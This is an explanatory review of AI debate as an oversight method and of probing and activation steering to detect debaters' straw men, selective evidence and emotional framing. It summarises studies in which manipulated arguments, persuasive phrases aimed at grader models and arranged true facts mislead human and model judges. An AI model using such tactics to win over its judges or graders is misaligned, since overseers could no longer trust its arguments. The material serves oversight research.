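# Controlling argumentative honesty in AI debate through internal interventions

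## What are AI debate and activation steering?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, or one model attacks an answer that the other has given. A person or a weaker model then judges which side is right. Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. The two methods come from separate lines of research, but steering is relevant to debate because a debater can win by misrepresenting its opponent or leaving out inconvenient facts, and its internal computations may show when it is doing so.

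### Why overseers need help

Developers train AI assistants partly on ratings. People, or models standing in for them, score answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed AI debate, sorts tasks by how hard they are for people to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that they can't demonstrate but can recognise when done well. In the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help.

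In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small decisions with several plausible options. It also has rules that are not in the instructions, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly. If raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

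### A debate from question to reward

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side makes a statement that the judge can assess and the other side has no useful reply to. The judge never has to weigh everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters follow only one line of dispute through a very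 large tree of possible arguments. Strong opponents should steer towards the point that decides the answer.

Debate formats differ a good deal. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used six-turn debates about detective stories, in which each side described the scene, then accused its suspect, then rebutted the other side. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a single solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge ruled on whether it was correct.

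The verdict can then serve as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model writes a solution and then, under a different prompt, writes a critique arguing against it. A weaker judge model, which is not trained, reads both and votes eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training adjusts the shared model to play both roles more successfully. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words because otherwise the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

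To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge. Michael and colleagues assign the consultant's answer at random, so it defends the wrong one half of the time. They intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer, because forcing a consultant to argue for something false makes the baseline artificially weak. Such comparisons have produced mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges became more accurate through debate, but weaker AI judges mostly did not.

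### The founding premise

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater defending a falsehood has to protect it against every reply the opponent might find, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If the claim holds, liars tend to lose, so training that rewards winning will favour telling the truth.

The rules of debate are meant to reward honesty, so the argument does not assume that either debater starts out honest. Irving and colleagues use the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They hope that, if the premise is right, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every such equilibrium. In their design, the debaters choose their answers freely and may even agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments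 instead assign one side the wrong answer, to measure whether the side with the right answer wins.

Whether the premise holds in a given setting has to be tested, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. The premise also doesn't account for debaters who mislead a judge with accurate evidence, which happened in the paper's own small experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Neither program could falsify a pixel, but a dishonest one could pick true pixels that made a 5 look like an 8. With six pixels revealed and both programs committed to a digit in advance, the dishonest one won about 11% of the time.

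Debaters have far more freedom with language than with pixels. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when every claim is accurate and the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater can therefore be honest in the narrow sense of asserting only what it believes and still make an *unfair argument*, one that moves the judge by distortion, omission or pressure.

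As a further safeguard, Irving and colleagues briefly suggested letting each debater see the opponent's activations (the numbers computed inside the model) from earlier turns. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, but they reported no experiment. The suggestion connects debate with the tools that researchers have since developed for reading and changing activations.

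### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates it. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. These running lists make up the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ in a form that amounts to:

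h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h is the list of numbers for one token, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already there. The plus signs show that layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a shared memory. A researcher can add a list of numbers to the stream between two layers, much as a layer does, and later layers will process the result like any other input.

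One can picture h as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space: the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. The usual linear probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the products, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect passages that people or models have labelled, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for passages with the property and low for the rest.

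Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the medical experiments of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear probe for whether a model's answer was correct reached 0.72, so it ranked a random pair of correct and incorrect answers in the right order about 72% of the time. AUROC does not determine what score should trigger an alarm or how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

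Steering needs a direction too, and the simplest recipe takes the difference between two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The h⁺ are activations from examples that show a behaviour and the h⁻ from examples that do not. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative value pushes it away. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, scaled v to length one, added it at layer 40 at every token, and used a run with α = 0 as the control.

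*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants of activation steering: activation addition computes v from a single pair of prompts, contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, and inference-time intervention shifts only the attention components whose activations best separate true from false answers. Other methods find the direction by gradient descent.

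### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the behaviour of interest is the *straw man*, which means refuting a weaker or more extreme version of what the opponent said. Two straw-man passages give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 5). Two fair passages give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the fair average from the straw-man average gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

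For the probe, let w be v scaled to length one, (0.6, 0.8). Setting b = −3.9 puts p = 0.5 halfway between the two averages. For a new passage with h = (4, 3), w·h = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so p = sigmoid(4.8 − 3.9) = sigmoid(0.9), or about 0.71, which means the passage is probably a straw man according to the probe.

The researcher can add the direction w to the activation h, subtract it, or remove it. Removing it means subtracting exactly as much of w as h contains, which gives h′ = h − (w·h)w.

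| Change to the activation | Result | w·h + b | Probe reading p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Add, α = 0.5 | (5.5, 5) | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Subtract, α = −0.5 | (2.5, 1) | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Remove | (1.12, −0.84) | −3.9 | 0.02 |

Two problems in this example can also occur in real models. First, a strong intervention can take a model outside its normal range. Removal brings w·h down to 0, which is lower than in any of the original passages, including the fair ones, whose values are 1.6 and 1.2. Second, an intervention can have unintended side effects. If the first of the two numbers also reflected how closely a speech quotes the opponent, subtracting v would alter that information too, because it cuts the number from 4 to 2.5.

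### Reading and intervening

The probe's output in the example falls from 0.71 to 0.17 because the researcher moved the activations along the same direction that the probe reads. The fall is not evidence of whether the model's next speech would contain fewer straw men. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but researchers have to change that information and observe the output to learn whether the model uses it.

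In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a probe reads from a model can differ from what drives the model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the activations into thousands of simpler components and ranked these in two ways, by how much weight the probe gave them and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 components. Removing components that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets that only the probe relied on and 1% for random sets.

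Even the removals that changed the model's answers did not make it more truthful. In one test of 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts, and accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40%.

A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a model ignores the information being probed. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. It also reports that probes read the count well from final-layer activations, which had no influence on the answer. The choice of direction matters as well. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that difference-of-means directions classified true and false statements about as accurately as directions from ordinary probe training, but had more effect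 on the model's outputs.

This leaves open whether probes and steering can make debaters argue more fairly and, if they can, whether judges will then pick the right answer more often. Fairer debaters might not improve judges' accuracy, because an intervention that weakens a debater's straw men might also weaken its sound rebuttals, which judges need to catch the other side's errors.

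## Which arguments count as unfair, and can they be labelled reliably?

A probe or steering vector for unfair argument can be no more reliable than the labels on the passages used to build it. This section covers the straw man, selective evidence and emotional framing. *Selective evidence* means presenting true facts that favour one side while leaving out relevant facts that do not. *Emotional framing* is wording chosen to persuade the judge, through feeling, of more than the evidence warrants. A labeller usually cannot recognise any of the three from the speech alone, because each is a mismatch between the speech and something outside it.

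### False, dishonest and misleading statements

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, and misleading if it leads the judge towards a conclusion that the facts do not support. A debater that misreads a document may say something false in good faith, a debater that tries to lie may say something true by accident, and a true and sincere statement can still mislead the judge.

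Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, had two experts mark 20 kinds of fallacy in Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. The experts had to judge whether the argument was valid, regardless of whether the statement was true or they agreed with it. Labellers of AI debates need the same rule, because a side can argue fairly or unfairly whether or not its answer is right. If labels follow correctness, a probe may learn to detect the side with the wrong answer instead of the unfair argument.

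### A courtroom example

Suppose a prosecutor accuses a former employee of breaking into a warehouse. Both advocates have the same file:

- A car-park camera filmed the defendant's van, and the image carries the time 21:40.
- A technician found that the camera's clock could be up to ten minutes fast or slow.
- The warehouse alarm, which has an accurate clock, went off at 21:42.
- The door system recorded the defendant's pass at 21:42.
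- The defendant had reported the pass missing the day before.
- Police found no stolen goods in the van.
- The intruder struck a guard, who bled heavily and spent two nights in hospital.

The defence advocate says that the time on the camera image is uncertain. Here are four possible replies from the prosecutor.

| Kind of reply | What the prosecutor says | What the labeller finds |
|---|---|---|
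| Fair | "I accept that the clock may be ten minutes out. That still puts the van there within twelve minutes of the alarm." | The reply answers the actual point and concedes what is true in it. |
| Straw man | "The defence wants you to ignore all camera evidence. Courts rely on cameras every day." | The defence spoke about one clock. |
| Selective | "The door system doesn't depend on the camera's clock, and it recorded the defendant's pass at 21:42." | The reply leaves out that the pass was missing. |
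| Emotional | "A guard lay bleeding on the floor, and the defence wants to quibble about minutes." | The injury has no bearing on the clock. |

The straw-man reply misstates what the defence said, but someone who checked only the claims about the break-in would find no error in any of the four replies.

### Straw man or reductio ad absurdum?

Labelling a straw man requires comparing the position the speaker attacks with the opponent's actual words. Ramponi and colleagues asked annotators to mark both the reported argument and the attack on it. In one of their examples, a post quotes a news bulletin as saying that good weather had allowed migrant landings on Lampedusa to continue, then asks whether "we" want a stormy sea to get rid of the migrants.

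*Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (Aikin and Casey, 2011) distinguishes three forms of the straw man fallacy and points out that each also has legitimate cases. The straw man distorts what the opponent said. The weak man picks out the opponent's weakest argument and treats it as the whole case. The hollow man attacks an argument that nobody in the dispute has made. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes that a weak man can quote the opponent accurately, so labellers need the opponent's whole speech, not just the sentence under attack. According to *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017), an audience can detect a straw man only if it knows what the correct representation would be. This is easier in AI debate because the transcript contains the opponent's words.

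A *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that a claim the opponent did make leads to an absurd result, can look very similar to a straw man. Suppose the defence had said, "A clock that might be wrong proves nothing." The prosecutor could fairly answer, "Then no clock proves anything, because any clock might be wrong." But the defence actually said that one camera's time is uncertain, and the same answer to that remark would be a straw man. A labeller can tell the two apart by writing out the steps from the opponent's claim to the absurd result. If a step needs a premise that the opponent has not accepted, the speaker has changed the opponent's position.

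An inaccurate restatement can strengthen an opponent's argument instead of weakening it. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call an inappropriately strengthened version an "iron man". If labellers marked every mismatch with the opponent's words, they would group iron men with straw men.

### Selective evidence or ordinary advocacy?

To identify selective evidence, the labeller has to compare the speech with all the evidence the speaker had. Ramponi and colleagues use the older name, cherry picking, and give the example of a post arguing that the river Dora is full of water, so there is no global warming. They say a cherry picker starts with a conclusion and looks for support, whereas hasty generalisation means drawing a conclusion from too little evidence. This distinction is of little use in debates with assigned sides, because every debater starts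 with a conclusion.

A broad definition of selective evidence would cover most of what debaters do when they argue for one side. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues told each debater to open with preselected facts that favoured its side. Both debaters had the whole story, and neither could invent facts. Labelling all those openings unfair would make the label useless, because it would not distinguish honest advocates from misleading ones.

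A narrower rule counts an omission as selective only if the missing fact undermines the fact that the speaker presents. The prosecutor in the example offers the pass record as a sign that the defendant was at the door. The report that the pass was missing makes the record much weaker evidence of that, so leaving the report out is selective. The absence of stolen goods in the van is a separate point for the defence and does not change what the pass record means, so a prosecutor who leaves it for the defence to raise is doing ordinary advocacy.

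The damage from an omission also depends on whether the opponent can supply the missing fact. Liu and colleagues allowed no new evidence in the rebuttals, so if the second speaker's main argument left out a fact that had not already come up, the first speaker could not add it afterwards. In consultancy, there is no opponent to supply it.

### Emotional framing or a truthful account of harm?

Some fallacy datasets treat any appeal to emotion as a fallacy. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, object that emotions can be justified, such as fear when the house is burning. So the labeller has to judge whether the feeling a passage invites matches how much the facts should count on the question in dispute.

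This involves checking both relevance and proportion. The guard's injury is irrelevant to the accuracy of a clock, but it matters a great deal if the court is deciding how serious the attack was. In that dispute, "The guard bled heavily and spent two nights in hospital" is a truthful account of harm, even if it upsets the judge, and leaving it out could be selective evidence. "The guard was butchered" would fail the check on proportion because it exaggerates the same injury. Ramponi and colleagues similarly distinguish *appeal to emotion*, which draws attention away from the main claim whatever the wording, from *loaded language*, which depends on the choice of words.

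Proportion is probably harder to label than relevance because it is a matter of degree. Labellers can say whether an injury is relevant to a clock, but they have no agreed scale for how much distress a head wound warrants.

### How far do human labellers agree?

In Ramponi and colleagues' study, two experts spent about 380 hours labelling 1,440 posts. After each of five rounds, they discussed their disagreements, correcting mistakes but keeping differences of interpretation. Their overall agreement on the type of fallacy was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.56 for straw man, 0.47 for appeal to emotion and 0.44 for loaded language. Cherry picking had the lowest agreement of all 20 types, at 0.34.

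Cherry picking probably scored low partly because social media posts do not come with all the relevant evidence, so the annotators had to rely on what they already knew. Labellers of a debate about a fixed text would have that evidence in front of them and might agree more often. Straw men and cherry picking were also rare, with 109 and 94 marked passages across both annotators, compared with 2,484 for loaded language. Researchers may therefore have to create examples deliberately to have enough to train a probe.

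Agreement was lower still among the crowdworkers Chen and colleagues hired, three of whom labelled each argument. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 for the type of fallacy and from about 0 to 0.14 for emotion. But the emotion question asked which feeling the reader had most strongly, not whether the wording went beyond the facts, and readers may well have different feelings without anyone making a mistake.

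Labellers also miss unfair passages. In a well-known set of news articles marked for propaganda techniques, agreement between labellers at the first stage was only 0.24 and 0.28. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) reports the dataset creators' explanation that labellers often missed passages that they accepted as propaganda when they saw them later. An unmarked passage in such a dataset may therefore still be unfair.

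### How well do models label fallacies?

Jose and Greenstadt tested whether models could take over this work. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in early 2024, to detect six propaganda techniques from the news dataset. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged passages that were correctly flagged with the share of real cases found. GPT-4 did best of the three, with an average of 0.16. A much smaller model trained for the task averaged 0.67, with scores ranging from 0.82 on flag-waving to 0.48 on appeals to fear. Many of the large models' errors were false alarms, though Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of these may have been real cases that the human annotators missed.

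Newer models do better, but how much depends on the task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 datasets into 46 tasks and examined three open models in detail on the fallacy tasks. The best F1 was 0.87 for deciding whether a forum post was a personal attack, 0.51 for sorting short arguments into 13 fallacy types, and 0.13 for marking fallacies in election debates. Scoring on the last task was unusually strict, since a marked passage got no credit if it began or ended one word off. All the models in the study are well behind the best of late 2026, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

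Its examples of confusion are still useful, because appeals to emotion caused several of them. One argument is that there must be objective right and wrong, since otherwise torturing babies for fun could be right. The dataset labels this an appeal to emotion, but Llama-3.3-70B labelled it a false dilemma because it offers only two options. That reading is reasonable, and a passage can commit both fallacies. Mistral-22B labelled a complaint about "lousy people" who abandon their pets a fallacy of relevance. In a third case, a student demands an A for having studied during a grandmother's funeral and turned down a heart transplant. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the right label early on, then moved to "fallacy of extension", the dataset's name for straw man, because the student was exaggerating. The reasoning also included the point that a straw man exaggerates the opponent's position and not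 the speaker's own, but it did not settle on a label before running out of space.

Unfinished answers also affected the scores. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen3-32B failed to finish on 78% of the argument-reasoning items, and Ajjour and colleagues gave those items random labels. A more basic limit for judging debates is that the 13-type task shows the model a single sentence or short argument without the opponent's speech. The model can therefore recognise the typical wording of a straw man but cannot check whether the opponent said something different.

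### Fallacies on request

Researchers can ask models to write unfair arguments if natural examples are scarce. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) covers three ways of avoiding an opponent's point: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the person) and red herring (changing the subject). Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompts and collected 23,990 responses from four models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused, and more than 99% of their responses contained a fallacy. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused 53%.

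Refusals depended far more on how the request was worded than on the claim. GPT-5.5 refused every request that mentioned a political campaign and named a fallacy. No model refused more than 0.6% of the time when the prompt cast it as a debate coach helping students to recognise manipulation. A debater trained to win would receive neither kind of request. The closest match is a plain request to deflect a claim without engaging with it, which GPT-5.5 refused 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 68%. These were single requests, so the results show what models will write when asked, but not how often they argue unfairly in a debate.

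The responses would need cleaning before anyone trained a probe on them. Under the debate-coach prompt, 89% to 99% of responses named the fallacy they contained, so a probe trained on them could score well by detecting words like "whataboutism". About half of DeepSeek's responses and 37% of Grok's contained two or more of the fallacies, so a set of responses labelled as red herrings would include many personal attacks.

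It is less clear whether the models wrote the fallacy that the prompt asked for. Kanke reports that when Claude and GPT complied, they substituted a different fallacy about half the time, based on match rates of 53% and 42%. But those rates almost exactly equal the shares of such requests that the two models did not refuse, which suggests that the calculation counted refusals as mismatches. If so, the models nearly always wrote the requested fallacy when they complied.

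Two other models did the labelling. They agreed closely on ad hominem (kappa 0.87) and less closely on red herring (0.68). Kanke did not have people check a sample of the labels, and points out that agreement between the models shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

### What labelling errors do to a probe or steering vector

Some disagreement is likely in any large set of labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples in a dataset of safety judgments. The effect of labelling errors on a probe or steering vector depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

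Suppose that a share e of the passages in each pile belongs in the other pile, and that these errors are random. Each average then mixes in some of the wrong kind, and the difference between the averages becomes

v(noisy) = (1 − 2e)v

In the earlier worked example, v was (3, 4). With 20% of the labels randomly wrong, it shrinks to (1.8, 2.4), which points the same way but is only 60% as long. The ordinary variation between passages does not shrink, so researchers need nearly three times as many examples to find the direction equally precisely. Random errors in 20% of the labels in each test pile also lower the AUROC of a probe that separates the true cases perfectly from 1 to about 0.80.

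More data can make up for random labelling errors, but not for systematic ones. Imagine that labellers mistake heated but fair replies for straw men, and that these replies, with average activations of (1, 8), make up a third of the examples labelled as straw men. The average for those examples moves from (4, 5) to (3, 6), and the steering vector changes from (3, 4) to (2, 5), which points more towards heated language. Subtracting it would calm the debater's tone but reduce the distortion less. If the same labellers then assessed the result, they would probably record fewer straw men and count the experiment as a success.

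Labelling errors are likely to follow a pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 models with labels from people. In studies where people agreed fairly well with each other, the models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In a debate, the ambiguous texts are likely to be fair arguments that resemble unfair ones, such as a reductio, a one-sided speech or an upsetting but accurate description.

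Emotional wording can also make other fallacies harder for labellers to identify. In Chen and colleagues' study, people identified the type of fallacy with an F1 of 0.56 in the original arguments and 0.47 after a model had added loaded words. The study's five fallacies did not include the straw man, but if loaded words have a similar effect there, labellers will often mark heated straw men as fair. That would bias the steering vector away from heated language, the opposite of the error in the example.

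One way to reduce the problem is to build the two piles from matched pairs, in which a model rewrites an argument to change only one feature. Chen and colleagues did this for emotional wording. People checked a sample and found that the rewriting made the argument more emotional in 94% of cases but also changed the reasoning in 11%, so someone would still have to read the pairs before using them.

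## Do unfair arguments win debates?

Unfair arguments are a problem for oversight if they change verdicts. In the most direct test so far, manipulative speeches won some debates that plainer ones would probably have lost. But the researchers could not measure the effect of straw men alone, and they did not test selective evidence or emotional framing. Most of the evidence on those two tactics comes from settings where nobody argues the other side.

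### An experiment with detective stories

An October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether unfair arguments win debates. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which a model rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of a manipulation from the effect of being right.

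| Manipulation | What the side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged its points to exploit first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, including straw men | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding words that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
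| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a bonus of 50 cents for choosing correctly. The researchers modelled the choice as

P(first speaker wins) = sigmoid(α + βX)

where X is 1 if the first speaker used a manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The constant α reflects how often the first speaker wins an ordinary debate, and β is the effect of the manipulation. The shift in percentage points comes from

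shift = ½[sigmoid(α + β) − sigmoid(α − β)]

Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this 17-point gap is 8.5 points, which differs from the reported 8.6 only because of rounding. So a side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if only it used a manipulation, and about 41% if only its opponent did.

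A combined shift this large would be rare if manipulation had no effect (p = 0.002). But the interval for each separate manipulation includes zero, and the four effects did not differ detectably from one another. The fallacy condition had only 16 debates, with five readers planned for each, and it mixed seven kinds of fallacy, so it gives no separate estimate for the straw man. The verbose side offered an extra reason, so it may have deserved some of its gain.

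Before showing the debates to people, the researchers screened them with six model judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they regenerated any that failed. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on at least one model judge, and the average fallacy or piece of jargon would probably have less effect. But a debater in training also learns what works on its judge, so the screened debates may reasonably approximate what training would produce.

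The opponents were less realistic because the researchers left their speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate. They therefore could not reply to the manipulated wording, even when it distorted their position. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when an opposing side can respond, but they did not test this with opponents who could respond to the manipulation itself. Since debate relies on opponents to expose bad arguments, the advantage might well be smaller in a live exchange.

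Some evidence suggests that pointing out which side is biased would help. When asked, 30% of participants could identify the biased side, and 11% could name the type of bias. Those who identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants were asked after they voted, so those who had voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

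Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of manipulation, but speaking order may not be the cause. The debater accusing the real culprit always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the two where it went first may have been easier. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

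### Fallacies and persuasive phrases against models

Models are easier to test than people, so there is more evidence on which fallacies sway them. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments would make six models abandon a right answer. They began with 1,952 factual questions and continued only if a model answered correctly and then rejected a wrong answer stated without argument. The model then faced up to three rounds of argument for the wrong answer, built on one of ten fallacies. Resistance is the share of these cases in which the model never switched to the wrong answer.

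Straw men were among the more effective attacks. Llama-3.1-405B resisted them in 57% of cases, compared with an average of 77% across the ten fallacies. DeepSeek-V3, the most resistant model tested, resisted straw men in 85% of cases and averaged 89% across all ten. The smallest Llama model resisted straw men in only 44% of cases. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and resistance generally improved with size, so current judges may do considerably better.

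The models that wrote these arguments used a mixture of true and invented facts as well as fallacies, while the screening step used only an unsupported claim. A model that passed the screening and was then persuaded may have believed the invented facts rather than been misled by the reasoning. Comparing the fallacies with each other is more informative, because all ten arguments about a question drew on the same material.

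Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can You Trick the Grader?* by adding persuasive phrases that left the substance unchanged. They asked 14 models to grade incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. Some solutions came with a remark that had no bearing on whether the mathematics was right, such as a claim that an expert had checked the work, that the author had made a great effort, or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before.

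The remarks often raised scores slightly. In the four models examined in most detail, mentioning effort raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of model and test, and appealing to the judge's past assessments raised it in 22. GPT-4o's largest increase was from 3.16 to 3.30. But on all six tests, it gave lower scores to solutions that included a claim that most people agreed with them.

In a variant closer to debate, a model compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding the appeal to past assessments to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all the gain came from comparisons that would have been ties. This suggests that such phrases work mainly when the judge is undecided, but the sample is small.

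### Misleading judges with true facts

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models draw unsupported conclusions from selected true facts. They used GPT-4.1-mini to select true fragments about real news events and arrange them into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. Other models read the posts and reported what they concluded. The researchers named the rumour only after this, and then asked whether the posts supported it.

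The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café described police surrounding the building, hostages at the windows and a count of 13 people. The model concluded with 0.88 confidence that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that everyone counted was a hostage.

The arrangement of the posts made a large difference. Readers accepted 77% of the rumours about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* when models in separate roles drafted, ordered and checked the material, compared with 27% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. A reviewing model that saw the original posts and five readers' reports still accepted between 58% and 70% of the rumours, depending on the group of models.

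These figures count claims, true or false, that the posts did not establish. They also come from a setting more like consultancy than debate, because no one was trying to show that the rumour was unsupported. In the café example, an opponent could do so in one sentence by pointing out that nobody has said all thirteen were hostages.

But one rebuttal may not be enough. In a separate test on 223 sets of misleading posts, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that most increased belief in the rumour when a model read it alone. The model then stopped accepting the rumour in about 16% of sets, compared with 5% when they deleted a random post. In most sets, the remaining posts were enough to sustain the belief. A debater who discredits one fact may therefore still lose to a well-arranged story, especially in formats with few speeches.

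### Does emotional framing change verdicts?

Emotional wording can hide a fallacy, but it is much less clear that it changes what people conclude. Chen and colleagues tested 200 fallacious arguments and 800 versions with added loaded words, vivid images or short personal stories. In the altered versions, readers' scores for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5% on average, and the share of arguments in which they noticed any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%.

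Yet readers found the emotional versions hardly more convincing, with an average increase of 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words made the type of fallacy hardest to identify, but they also made the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. Emotion may have had little effect because the arguments were weak to begin with, as 59% of all ratings were the lowest of five. A debate judge only has to give a fallacy no weight, not name it, so the fact that readers named fewer fallacies is not evidence of worse verdicts.

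Readers who said an argument made them feel fear or sadness found it more convincing and were worse at naming its fallacy than readers who felt nothing in particular. Fear and sadness may interfere with reasoning, or people may feel afraid or sad because the argument has already convinced them.

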